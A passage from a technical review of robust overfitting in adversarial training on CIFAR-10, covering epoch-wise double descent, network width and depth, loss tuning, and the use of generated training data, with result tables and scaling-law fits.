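| SGD, falling from 0.1 to 0 along a cosine curve | Yes |
| SGD, 0.1, then 0.01 from epoch 100 and 0.001 from epoch 500 | No |

Only the stepped schedule, the one closest to normal practice, shows no second fall within 1,000 epochs. Dong, Liu and Shang suggest that its very small late learning rate only delays the fall. Without a longer run this is a guess, but it is plausible because the cosine schedule's learning rate stays above 0.01 until about epoch 795, whereas the stepped schedule's is at 0.01 or below for 900 of its 1,000 epochs.

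The exception also doesn't quite fit the effective-complexity account. A learning-rate cut helps a network fit its attacked training images, so the stepped run should have been among the first to get past the peak. Perhaps the weights still have to change a lot after the network has fitted the training set, and updates at a very small learning rate change them too slowly.

### Budget and data quality on 5,000 images

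To find out what controls the curve, Dong, Liu and Shang trained WRN-28-5 on random subsets of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. These runs used Adam at a fixed learning rate of 0.0001, again for 1,000 epochs with batches of 128 images and no weight decay.

They first varied the perturbation budget. With a budget of zero, there was no double descent. As the budget grew, a rise in test error appeared and became larger. At around 4/255, the error fell again to a second minimum about as low as the first, or lower, which they take as a sign that longer training can still help.

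It is not entirely clear which perturbation budget they used to test these networks. Their general settings specify 8/255, but they treat the zero-budget run as ordinary training measured by ordinary accuracy, which suggests that they matched the test budget to the training budget.

At 4/255 they also varied the number of PGD steps. This barely changed the curves, except for the tiny WRN-28-1/8. Extra steps make PGD only slightly more successful, so Dong, Liu and Shang wouldn't expect them to add much label noise.

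To score each training image for the data-quality experiment, they trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 with PGD, kept its most robust checkpoint, and recorded the probability it gave to the correct label for the unaltered image. They repeated this ten times from different random starts to get a steadier estimate. Ordinary training would not have worked as well, because it produces a network that is extremely confident about almost every training image.

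They then ranked the images by score, chose a cut-off and drew a random, class-balanced set from the images below it. A lower cut-off gave a set with lower average quality. The double descent appeared and grew as quality fell. With relatively high-quality images, the second minimum was about as good as the first.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean the label is doubtful. A truck photographed from an odd angle may get a low score even though everyone would call it a truck. The experiment shows that images that are difficult for robust networks make the rise worse, and ambiguous labels are only one possible reason for the difficulty.

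It also seems to conflict with the work of Yu, Han and colleagues, who traced the decline to easy images. But they classed an image as easy if its current loss was low, so they would have counted a low-quality image as easy if the network had just memorised it. Neither group checked how much the low-quality images overlapped with the easy ones.

In the remaining 5,000-image experiment, Dong, Liu and Shang ran ordinary training on a fixed set of adversarial images, without further attacks. Test error also rose and then fell a second time, so the second fall doesn't depend on perturbations that keep changing with the network.

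### Whether the second minimum is lower

In ordinary training, Nakkiran and colleagues found a lower test error at the end than at the first minimum when 10% of the labels were wrong.

The evidence for adversarial training is more limited. Dong, Liu and Shang report that the second minimum in robust test error is as low as the first, or lower, only at budgets near 4/255. They also report a second minimum as low as the first with relatively high-quality data. Both results come from 5,000 images. For WRN-28-5 at 8/255, they report that robust test error falls again but don't say that it returns to its first minimum.

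This is roughly what one would expect if a larger budget acts like more label noise. In ordinary training, simple stopping rules work again once the noise is high enough, so 8/255 may correspond to a noise level at which the model from the first minimum is the one to keep. This is only an analogy, since nobody has put budgets and proportions of wrong labels on a common scale.

Returning to the same run's first minimum in robust error would also be a low bar, because a run at a fixed learning rate misses the sharp improvement that follows a learning rate cut. Gowal and colleagues found that leaving out weight decay also makes the best checkpoint less robust.

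The long run needs to beat a conventional run stopped at its peak. Dong, Liu and Shang provide a suitable comparison for WRN-28-5, a 160-epoch run with weight decay and tenfold learning-rate cuts at epochs 80 and 120. It reached 49.85% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and ended at 42.89%. They give no AutoAttack results for the 1,000-epoch runs, so it isn't clear that the model at the second minimum of robust error would beat even 42.89%.

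### From 5,000 images to 50,000

Dong, Liu and Shang tested the effect of training set size with both SGD and Adam. More images reduced the area under the curve but did not change its shape much. This reasonably supports using small sets to study *whether* a second fall occurs.

Results from training on a tenth of the data are weaker support for the claim that the second minimum matches the first, because a network trained on so little data is less robust to begin with and its first minimum is easier to match. Nakkiran and colleagues would also expect the peak in robust error to come later with a larger training set, because the network has more data to fit.

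Training on fewer images also means fewer weight updates per epoch. At 128 images per batch, 1,000 epochs on 5,000 images is 40,000 updates, about as many as 102 epochs on all 50,000. The 5,000-image runs therefore went through the entire rise and second fall in robust error in roughly half the updates of a standard 200-epoch run on the full set. In these experiments, "long training" refers to the number of times the network sees each image.

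### What the shape says about the cause

Dong, Liu and Shang reason that label noise causes double descent in ordinary training, so the subtler label noise that attacks introduce explains the rise in robust test error. When they inspected altered versions of the lowest-scoring images, the original labels still fit, but the images were slightly more ambiguous.

A matching curve alone does not establish this. Nakkiran and colleagues believe double descent isn't fundamentally about label noise, and they treat added noise as a stand-in for anything that makes the task a poor match for the functions the network can learn.

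Their thought experiment uses labels that look random to the network but follow a fixed, hidden rule. They would expect an identical double descent even though nothing about those labels is uncertain. Adversarial training plausibly creates a mismatch of its own, since the network has to give one answer throughout a region around each image. It could therefore produce the same curve even when every label is correct.

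Experiments that change the labels are more informative. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2021) reproduced epoch-wise double descent in ordinary training, then replaced the fixed labels with targets that it updated during training. Test error rose slightly before the updates began at epoch 40 and fell steadily afterwards. Similarly, corrected labels nearly eliminated robust overfitting in Dong, Liu and Shang's experiments, so changing the labels can counter the rise in error in both ordinary and adversarial training.

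The second fall might still have a different cause from the rise. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* proposes that some features in the training data are informative but slow to learn, and that test error falls again once the network learns them. If that also happens in adversarial training, label noise could cause the rise without contributing to the second fall.

Double descent can also appear along axes other than training length. Dong, Liu and Shang distinguish their result from 2021 work by Yaodong Yu and colleagues, where the horizontal axis is the size of the perturbation. They suspect that the curve in that work has more to do with the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. Each point on it is a separate network trained with its own perturbation budget, so the curve can't show whether any one network recovers with further training. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially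 Robust Models* (2020), the axis is the number of training images, and again each point is a different model.

### Replication and cost

The closest thing to an independent repeat is a run by Wang and colleagues at a constant learning rate. Robust test accuracy never declined in that run, so it could not show a recovery. The network, trained with weight decay, stopped improving on the attacked training images well before it had fitted them all. This is compatible with the double-descent account, in which a network that never gets close to fitting its training set never reaches the peak in test error.

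The fixed-rate runs with a second fall in robust error all left out weight decay, which narrows the finding. Weight decay doesn't rule out the effect in ordinary training, where Nakkiran and colleagues still saw it in a convolutional network with 20% wrong labels.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Soften to Defend Towards Adversarial Robustness via Self Guided Label Refinement*, connect robust overfitting to the memorisation of noisy labels and refine the labels to reduce it. They build on the label-noise part of the argument, which doesn't depend on a second fall. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) studies double descent over epochs, but with noisy data rather than adversarial training. So far, only Dong, Liu and Shang seem to have compared widths over 1,000 epochs of adversarial training.

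One reason may be the computation required. Robust test accuracy in a conventional CIFAR-10 run peaks at around epoch 110, so training for 1,000 epochs takes about nine times as much computation as stopping there. With ten-step PGD, 1,000 epochs take about as much computation as 10,000 epochs of ordinary training.

Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 images to find the peak. Attacking these images once per epoch with the same ten steps adds about 2% to the computation needed to attack the other 49,000.

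Most practitioners would also never see a second fall, because they stop training early. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) makes the related point that double descent in network size is no longer expected when early stopping is used. For a network trained at 8/255, nine times as much training would be worthwhile only if the second minimum were clearly lower than the first, and no published figure shows that it is.

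## Wider and larger models

On CIFAR-10, larger networks are usually more robust than smaller ones, both at their best checkpoint and at the end of training. The gap between best and final robustness remains, shrinking only a little in the largest networks. One might expect larger networks to overfit more if a close fit to the training images causes robust overfitting, because widening a network, like training it for longer, lets it fit those images more closely.

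As with longer schedules, a wider network can be more robust at both the best and final checkpoints and still have a larger gap between them. Most studies of model size report only the best checkpoint, so the final accuracy and the gap are unknown.

### Width at the best and last checkpoints

Rice and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of depth 28 at a range of widths, with the same settings for each and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Doubling the width factor roughly quadruples the number of weights, because each layer connects every input channel to every output channel. The errors below were measured under 10-step PGD, while the weight counts and the last column are calculated.

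| Width factor | Weights (millions) | Best robust error (%) | Final robust error (%) | Gap (points) | Gap as a share of best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 | 14.4% |
| 20 | 146 | 41.8 | 48.8 | 7.0 | 12.0% |

The wider network is better on all three measures. Its advantage is larger at the end of training (2.6 points) than at the best checkpoint (1.4 points), so its gap is 1.2 points smaller. Each row comes from a single run, but the difference is probably real. When Dong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times, its gap under the same kind of attack had a standard deviation of only 0.11 points.

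Widening the network adds many weights for a small reduction in the gap. If every doubling of width removed another 1.2 points, closing the gap would take about six more doublings and some 4,000 times as many weights. Two widths are too few to establish such a trend, and Rice and colleagues could not run a width factor above 20 on their hardware.

Choosing the right checkpoint matters much more than widening the network. The network with width factor 10 has an error under attack 5.6 percentage points lower at its best checkpoint than the network with width factor 20 (WRN-28-20) has at the end of training. Even a pre-activation ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, has a lower error than the final WRN-28-20 if training stops at the right time (46.7% compared with 48.8%).

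Dong and colleagues also report best and final accuracies for three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. VGG-16 is a 16-layer version of VGG-11.

| Network | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Gap as a share of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 48.52 | 43.02 | 5.50 | 11.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 52.64 | 44.92 | 7.72 | 14.7% |
| WRN-34-10 | 55.83 | 49.52 | 6.31 | 11.3% |

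Here too, the large Wide ResNet has a smaller gap than the ResNet-18. But VGG-16 has the smallest gap in percentage points and is the least robust of the three at both checkpoints, so a small gap does not mean that a network is robust. Both the design and the size of the network evidently matter.

Very narrow networks may have no gap. Yu, Zhou and colleagues saw robust overfitting in a Wide ResNet of depth 34 with width factor 7, but not with width factor 1. Rice and colleagues report a gap at every width, though random fluctuation alone would produce a small gap. Together, the results suggest that the gap first grows with width and then shrinks slightly. Memorisation could explain the growth, since a narrow network can't fit its attacked training images closely, but it doesn't explain why the gap would then shrink in wider networks, which can fit them even better.

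### Double descent as networks widen

That improvement may be due to model-wise double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as networks get larger. Rice and colleagues saw this pattern in the robust test error of their fully trained networks. The second fall began at a width factor of about 5 and continued up to 20.

In the usual account of double descent, the peak occurs where a network can only just fit its training set. The adversarial results match this only loosely, because the networks were still far from fitting all their attacked training images at width factor 5. The effective-complexity hypothesis of Nakkiran and colleagues doesn't specify how large the harmful range is, so an early peak doesn't refute it, but nobody could have used it to predict a peak at that width either.

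Extra complexity from width lowers robust error, while extra complexity from training raises it. With a width factor of 10, robust error rises from 43.2% at the best epoch to 51.4% at the last. Increasing the width factor to 20 lowers the last-epoch error to 48.8%. The two effects are compatible because width and training length can vary separately.

At every width, the best checkpoint had a higher robust error on the training images than the final network did, so fitting those images more closely went with worse test performance within each run. Yet Rice and colleagues found that the lowest test error of each run kept falling as the networks got wider. For robust overfitting to occur, a run has to fit its training images more closely as it continues, but the network's capacity to fit them does not have to increase.

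### Depth and width together

Gowal and colleagues varied depth and width together, training Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They report only the best checkpoint, so their results don't show how size affects final accuracy or the gap. The robust accuracies below are percentages, measured under their mixture of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted.

| Depth | Width factor 10 | Width factor 15 | Width factor 20 |
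|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 50.80 | 51.79 | 51.78 |
| 34 | 51.18 | 51.12 | 52.91 |
| 40 | 51.89 | 52.18 | 53.19 |
| 46 | 52.02 | 52.74 | 53.24 |

Accuracy rises unevenly from the smallest network to the largest, by 2.4 points in total. Some of the unevenness is probably chance. The 0.06-point drop from width factor 10 to 15 at depth 34, for example, is well within the 0.23-point standard deviation between runs of the smallest network.

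Adding depth improves robustness more per added weight than adding width. Averaged over the table, raising the width factor from 10 to 20 adds 1.3 points and increasing the depth from 28 to 46 adds 1.2, but the first change multiplies the number of weights by four and the second by 1.8. WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20 have almost the same number of weights and took about the same time to train (five hours), but the deeper WRN-46-15 was 0.96 points more robust.

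Added capacity helps less at the largest sizes. Gowal and colleagues also trained two networks with an improved recipe that combined TRADES, weight averaging and a smoother activation function. A WRN-34-20 with 186 million weights reached 56.86% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a WRN-70-16 with 267 million reached 57.20%, a gain of about a third of a point from 44% more weights.

### Retuning the loss for wider networks

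Comparisons like these hold the training settings fixed, which may put wide networks at a disadvantage. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* examines one setting in particular, the weight that the loss gives to robustness. It writes the loss for an image $x$ with label $y$ as

$$\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\Big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)-\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\Big]$$

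The first term is the loss on the clean image, and the second is the extra loss that an attack can cause. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives ordinary adversarial training. TRADES replaces the bracket with a measure of how far the attack moves the network's predicted probabilities, and usually uses $\lambda=6$.

A network is robust on an image if it classifies the clean image correctly and keeps the same prediction under every perturbation within the budget. The paper defines perturbation stability as the share of images that meet the second condition, whether or not the prediction is correct. A network that gives every image the same label is therefore perfectly stable, even though it misclassifies every image that belongs to another class.

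The paper trained Wide ResNets of depth 34 with TRADES on CIFAR-10 and tested them against 20-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Each result is the average of three runs.

| Width factor | Clean accuracy at λ = 6 (%) | Stability at λ = 6 (%) | Robust accuracy at λ = 6 (%) | Best λ | Robust accuracy at best λ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.26 | 69.33 | 47.81 | 9 | 48.01 |
| 5 | 84.44 | 68.27 | 54.45 | 12 | 55.61 |
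| 10 | 84.90 | 67.25 | 54.18 | 18 | 56.43 |

At the usual $\lambda$, wider networks have higher clean accuracy but lower stability. Between width factors 5 and 10 the two effects roughly cancel, so robust accuracy barely changes. With the best $\lambda$ for each width, the wider network has 0.8 points higher robust accuracy. Researchers often tune $\lambda$ on a small network and reuse it on a large one, which would make extra width look less useful than it is.

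In ordinary adversarial training, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 also increased the robust accuracy of the WRN-34-10, from 50.12% to 55.78%, and hardly changed its clean accuracy. The best $\lambda$ for this network may be above 2, the largest value the paper tried.

Under other attacks (C&W, FAB and Square), the network with width factor 10 was more robust than the one with width factor 5 even at $\lambda=6$. Raising $\lambda$ to 18 still helped the wider network, but measuring with PGD alone exaggerates the benefit. The gain was about 2.1 points under PGD but only 0.55 under C&W.

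The paper also describes a way to tune $\lambda$ that takes less compute. The method finds the best value for a very narrow network, records the ratio between the two terms of the loss at the end of training, and then adjusts $\lambda$ during the wide network's training to keep that ratio. For the WRN-34-10, this reached 56.46% in 50 GPU-hours, while trying six values reached 56.43% in 192 GPU-hours.

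These runs used the paper's rapid learning-rate decay, which prevents overfitting, so they can't show how the gap depends on width. In separate runs on the standard TRADES schedule, robust accuracy did decline, and the paper attributes this mainly to a fall in stability, one component of robust accuracy. That agrees with the earlier finding that clean accuracy usually holds up while robust accuracy falls. But stability falls throughout training, even while robust accuracy is still rising, so its fall doesn't explain why robust accuracy starts to decline when it does.

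### Capacity and what training reaches

If larger networks are more robust, it may be because smaller ones lack the capacity to fit attacked images. Dong and colleagues tested capacity by giving every CIFAR-10 training image a random label. A network can't fit these labels by learning what cats or trucks look like, so it has to memorise the label of each image. Under attack, it must also give the memorised label for every perturbed version of the image that the attack allows.

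A WRN-28-10 trained with TRADES at a budget of 8/255 reached 99.55% robust accuracy on randomly labelled training images and 0.15% on test images. The same network trained with plain PGD failed to fit the random labels at all.

Using a larger network did not make plain PGD training converge. Dong and colleagues tried a WRN-34-20 and a WRN-70-16, the latter with more than seven times as many weights as the WRN-28-10. Changing the optimizer, the learning rate or the number of attack steps did not help either. Training converged when they reduced the perturbation budget to 1/255, but not at 2/255.

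What worked was a change to the early part of training. Dong and colleagues minimised a mixture of the clean loss and the adversarial loss,

$$(1-\gamma)\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\gamma\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)$$

and raised $\gamma$ gradually from 0 to 1. By the end, the loss is exactly that of plain PGD training, and the network fits the random labels. The network could therefore represent a solution all along, but plain PGD training from a random start didn't find it.

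Dong and colleagues blame unstable gradients. When the weights move slightly, the worst perturbation for an image can change completely, and the gradient changes with it. They prove that a small step in the weights can change the gradient of the adversarial loss by up to $2\epsilon K$ more than it changes the gradient of the clean loss, where $K$ is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes with the input. This is only an upper limit, but in their measurements the gradients of PGD training did change abruptly after small steps, while those of TRADES changed more smoothly. TRADES starts out much like ordinary training because its clean loss dominates at first. For about 25 epochs, its clean accuracy on the random labels rose while its robust accuracy did not.

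In some of Dong and colleagues' experiments, the usual regularisers made this kind of memorisation harder. With random crops, flips and weight decay, TRADES reached 69.62% robust accuracy on randomly labelled training images, about 30 points less than without them. Dong and colleagues still conclude that these regularisers don't significantly affect a network's ability to memorise.

Plain PGD training with the correct labels and no regularisers also brings a WRN-28-10 to nearly 100% robust accuracy on its training images, so a lack of capacity can't be the main reason a WRN-28-20 does better on test images. The extra width more likely changes which of the many possible solutions training finds.

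To find a property of the trained network that would identify the better solutions, Dong and colleagues compared four measures of complexity across networks trained with correct and random labels. Three of the four, including two based on the size of the weights, couldn't reliably predict the robust generalization gap, and some networks trained on random labels even scored as simpler than those trained on correct ones. Flatness, meaning how little the adversarial loss changes when the weights move in a random direction, was the most reliable measure.

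They also found that mostly the same images are hard for networks of different sizes. They ranked training images by adversarial loss in a WRN-28-10 and a ResNet-18. The rank correlation was 0.78, which means that about 89% of image pairs were in the same order in both rankings. The correlation was 0.85 between two networks with the same architecture but different random initializations. If hard images contribute to robust overfitting, as the label-noise explanation implies, this overlap could be one reason the gap persists in large networks.

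### A model in which size can hurt

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, study a model simple enough for them to calculate robust test error exactly. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. Its label is $y=\langle x,\beta\rangle+\xi$, where $\beta$ is a fixed vector of length 1 and $\xi$ is noise with variance $\tau^2$. The learner fits

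$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\theta_j\,\sigma(\langle w_j,x\rangle)$$

where $\sigma$ is a shifted ReLU (it is constant for negative inputs and rises linearly for positive ones). This is a two-layer network whose first-layer weights $w_j$ are random and never change. Training adjusts only the $N$ numbers $\theta_j$, to minimise the worst-case squared error on $n$ training examples when an attack can move each input by an ℓ2 distance of up to $\epsilon$.

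The ratio $N/n$ is the number of trainable weights per training example. Hassani and Javanmard derive the robust test error in the limit where $N$, $n$ and the input dimension $d$ all grow in fixed proportion. Simulations with $d=100$ and $n=300$ matched the formula closely. With three training examples per input dimension, the effect of model size depends on the perturbation budget and the noise.

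| Budget | Noise variance | Robust test error as N/n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.5 | Peaks at N/n = 1, then falls to its lowest value in the largest models |
| Up to 0.5 | 0 | Reaches its lowest value at a finite N/n above 1, then rises |
| Up to 0.05 | 0.5 | Reaches its lowest value at a finite N/n above 1, then rises |
| 1 or more | All three levels shown | Rises to a peak at N/n above 1, then falls, but stays above its starting value |

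Performance therefore keeps improving with model size only when there is almost no attack. At small perturbation budgets, some overparameterisation helps, but too much hurts. At large budgets, all larger models do worse than one with almost no features.

With 300 training examples in 100 dimensions, a noise variance of 0.5 and a perturbation budget of 1, a model with almost no features predicts roughly zero for every input, and its robust error is $1+0.5=1.5$. Adding features raises the error until the model has more than 300 of them. The error then falls, but it stays above 1.5 however many more are added.

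This happens partly because a budget of 1 is enormous in this model. An attack of that size can shift $\langle x,\beta\rangle$, the quantity the model is trying to predict, by a full standard deviation. Even someone who knew the true $\beta$ and predicted $\langle x,\beta\rangle$ would have a robust error of

$$\tau^2+\epsilon^2+2\epsilon\tau\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 2.6$$

which is much worse than predicting zero. Under such a strong attack, learning the true relationship accurately does harm, so it is unsurprising that extra features do too. CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is very different, since its classes are far enough apart that a classifier could in principle resist every attack of that size.

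The results at small budgets are more relevant, but they also depend on the task being simple. At a budget of 0.1 with 100 or 1,000 training examples per dimension, robust error rose with $N/n$ over the entire range in one of the noise settings. The true relationship is linear, so with that much data a small model can presumably capture it, and more features mainly add sources of error. Image classes don't follow such a simple rule, and wider networks can learn better features because all their layers are trained.

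The model also has no epochs. It describes the weights that minimise the training loss, so it is closer to a network's final checkpoint than to its best one and gives no gap between the two. It doesn't match the width sweep well even for final checkpoints. Rice and colleagues found that final robust error was falling again from about width factor 5, where a Wide ResNet of depth 28 has about 180 weights per training image, and kept falling up to about 2,900 weights per image. Weights in a deep network aren't equivalent to random features, so one ratio can't be converted into the other.

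### Size and the slope of the loss

Other theoretical work examines how steeply a network's output or loss can change with its input, since a gentle slope limits the damage a small perturbation can do. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* proves that for a simple network with $H$ layers of width $m$, the slope of the loss is at most of order $\sqrt{mH}$. Doubling the width raises this limit by about 41%, and the paper uses this to explain why wider networks are less stable. But a higher limit doesn't mean that wider networks are actually steeper, and the proof applies only when the perturbation budget is very small and the weights stay close to their starting values. The paper's measurements are better evidence. In networks trained with TRADES, the steepest slope found during the attack was larger when the network was wider.

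Another result, the "law of robustness", seems to favour large networks. As Hassani and Javanmard summarise it, if a model with $N$ weights exactly fits $n$ training examples of dimension $d$, then for certain kinds of data its slope must be at least of order $\sqrt{nd/N}$. Doubling a network's width quadruples $N$ and so halves this minimum.

The two results are compatible. A wider network could fit the training data with a gentler slope, but training doesn't necessarily find that solution. Retuning $\lambda$ helps because it pushes training harder toward such a solution. Hassani and Javanmard add that fitting the training data exactly may not be the best way to make a network robust, in which case the minimum slope needed to fit the data matters less.

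Size has a much weaker effect in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 theorem on vision transformers. The limit on the budget in their first range shrinks with the logarithm of the attention layer's size, so enlarging that layer 16-fold, from 64 to 1,024, would lower the limit by only about 40%.

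## Additional and generated training data

Adding training images is the most reliable way found so far to remove the decline in robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10. With enough extra images, accuracy holds steady or keeps rising in runs many times longer than 200 epochs. Extra images also help determine whether the decline depends on the number of weight updates or on the number of times the network sees each image, a question that experiments on the original dataset leave open.

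### What an epoch counts

When training uses only the original 50,000 images, an epoch is both one pass over every image and, at a given batch size, a fixed number of weight updates, so the two can't be separated. With added data, researchers usually still define an epoch as 50,000 images, whatever their source, and fill each batch with a fixed mixture of original and added images.

Gowal and colleagues have two standard setups, and the one with extra data uses twice as many epochs but only a quarter as many updates. Without extra data, they train for 200 epochs, which takes 78,000 updates. With 500,000 added images, they train for 400 epochs in larger batches, which takes 19,500 updates. Half of each of these larger batches is original images. The network sees each original image about 200 times in both setups, but each added image only about 20 times.

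The decline could follow the number of updates, the number of passes over the original images, or the average number of passes over all distinct images in the training set. The experiments below fit the third possibility best.

### Half a million extra photographs

The first added images were real photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures. Researchers labeled them with an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. These automatic labels are called pseudo-labels.

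Rice and colleagues trained a pre-activation ResNet-18 with 500,000 such images, which made up half of each batch. Robust test error was 40.2% at its best and averaged 47.1% over the last five epochs. They attributed this 6.9-point gap mainly to fluctuation. Robust error varied by almost 10 points even after training had converged, and the smoothed curve was fairly flat.

The numbers support this interpretation. If robust error varied independently between epochs around a constant level, with the standard deviation of 4.3 points seen at the end of the run, the best of any ten epochs should beat the average by about 6.6 points. Clean error was also unstable, at 17.2% for the best checkpoint and 23.0% on average at the end, whereas it barely moves in ordinary robust overfitting. The practical advice is the same, because the benefit of the extra data depended on picking a good checkpoint. The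 average final network was no better than one trained without extra data and stopped early.

Gowal and colleagues varied how long they trained a WRN-28-10 with the same 500,000 images, again using a budget of 8/255 and their mixture of strong attacks.

| Epochs | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85.62 | 53.20 |
| 200 | 89.74 | 57.37 |
| 400 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| 800 | 91.09 | 56.98 |

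With half a million extra images, the best training length is 400 epochs, compared with 200 in the sweep without extra data. Training for 800 epochs still lowers the score by 1.43 points, much more than the standard deviation of 0.25 points between runs at 400 epochs. Both sweeps report the score of each run's best checkpoint, so this drop is a difference between peak scores, not the gap between a run's best and final checkpoints.

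Adding more photographs did not always improve robust accuracy. When Gowal and colleagues collected their own sets from the same source, robust accuracy was 57.29% with 200,000 images, 59.12% with 500,000 and 58.89% with a million. They took the images that a classifier most confidently assigned to a CIFAR-10 class, so a larger set includes images the classifier was less confident about, which may not belong to any of the ten classes.

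### Generated images and the size of the gap

An image generator avoids that shortage. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in a series of steps. They trained a WRN-28-10 with TRADES and weight averaging for 400 epochs at 8/255, with 30% original and 70% generated images in each batch. The runs differed only in how many generated images were available, since all had the same number of updates and the same smoothly falling learning rate.

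The learning curves show severe robust overfitting without generated images. Robust test accuracy drops after an early peak while the training loss approaches zero, and by the end of training, robust accuracy is nearly 60 points higher on training images than on test images. As the number of generated images grows, accuracy falls on the training images and rises on the test images. The accuracies below were measured under AutoAttack. The last column is calculated by dividing the number of images the network had processed by the number of different images available.

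| Generated images | Best epoch | Best robust accuracy (%) | Final robust accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Average passes per image at the best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.37 | 45.29 | 9.08 | 91 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71 | 48.85 | 6.86 | 86 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85 | 53.42 | 5.43 | 91 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91 | 59.11 | 0.80 | 73 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76 | 62.77 | −0.01 | 36 |
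| 1 million | 394 | 63.35 | 63.50 | −0.15 | 19 |
| 5 million | 395 | 64.05 | 64.05 | 0.00 | 4 |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53 | 64.51 | 0.02 | 0.4 |

The gap shrinks with every addition and is gone by 500,000 generated images. In the first three rows, the peak moves from epoch 91 to epoch 274 but always comes after roughly 90 passes over the average image. With 200,000 generated images, the whole run makes only 80 passes, and the peak comes near the end. With 500,000 or more, the run ends long before 90 passes.

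The number of updates explains this less well. In another experiment without generated data, Wang, Pang and colleagues used batches of 2,048 images instead of 512, so each epoch had a quarter as many updates. The peak came at epoch 86, after about 2,100 updates, compared with about 8,900 in the first row of the table. When they extended that run to 800 epochs, which also stretched the learning-rate schedule, the peak came at epoch 88.

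Repeating the original images doesn't seem to be enough to make robust accuracy decline, provided they are a small part of the mixture. In the longest run, which used 20 million generated images, the network trained on each original image about 480 times, but on the average image in the mixture only six times. Robust accuracy didn't fall, even though the original images were repeated more often than in the 400-epoch run that lost 9 points.

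The figure of ninety passes is not universal. It comes from a handful of single runs with one recipe, and in earlier experiments on the original data, moving the learning-rate cut also moved the start of the decline. If the average number of passes is what matters, the same recipe with 500,000 generated images should start to lose robust accuracy after about 1,000 epochs. Wang, Pang and colleagues stopped at 400 epochs, so testing this would require a longer run.

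With 20 million generated images, longer training raised final accuracy under AutoAttack from 63.84% after 400 epochs to 67.10% after 1,600 and 67.30% after 2,400. The best and final checkpoints never differed by more than 0.3 points. Without generated images, extending training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%, and the final checkpoint was 8.55 points below the best.

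Generated images help even when the generator was trained on CIFAR-10 itself and adds no new photographs, apparently because its variations differ enough that memorising one is little use for the next. The real data used to train the generator still affects how high accuracy goes. On Tiny-ImageNet, a million images from a generator trained on that dataset alone gave 23.40% robust accuracy, while a generator trained on the full ImageNet gave 31.30%.

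Robust accuracy also depends on the quality of the generated images. The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. With a million generated images in each case, cutting the generator to five steps raised the FID from 1.82 to 35.54 and lowered robust accuracy from 63.35% to 57.78%, which was still higher than without generated images.

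### Seeing each image once

If repetition causes the decline, the most direct remedy is never to repeat an image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, a study of 238 training runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. To fit their formulas, they trained Wide ResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images at seven levels of quality. Apart from rare repeats, each network trained on each image only once.

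One larger run used 300 million generated images and no original ones. It reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, higher than the 70.69% that Wang, Pang and colleagues achieved with both original and generated images.

In a single-pass run, the network never sees the same training image twice, so it has no repeated images to memorise. Its loss on each batch, measured before the update, is an unbiased estimate of its loss on new images from the same generator. The robust generalization gap on generated images is therefore zero on average. The network can still adapt to quirks of the generator that real photographs lack, which could in principle lower its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set.

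What limits robustness in such a run is the size of the network, the number of images and their quality. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the loss on attacked test images as

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\eta}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. The third is what remains with unlimited amounts of both. The fitted values are $A=6.69$, $B=9.89$, $E=0.48$, $\alpha=0.24$, $\beta=0.23$, $\zeta=-0.28$ and $\eta=0.16$. The formula also predicted the loss well for two sets of generated images that had played no part in the fitting.

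A second fit converts the loss $L$ to accuracy, which is roughly $1.26-0.75L$. The predictions below are calculated from the published constants and give accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is about a point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Setting | Predicted robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 267 million weights, 100 million images, FID 1.65 | 70.8 |
| Twice as many weights | 71.5 |
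| Twice as many images | 72.0 |
| Perfect images (FID 0) | 74.3 |
| Unlimited weights and images, FID 1.65 | 83.7 |
| Unlimited weights and images, FID 0 | 89.8 |

At this point, perfecting the generator would help more than doubling the size of either the network or the dataset. The best of the seven sets already had an FID of 1.65.

The formula fitted badly when Bartoldson and colleagues included their worst images, so they tried another in which poor quality limits the benefit of adding data:

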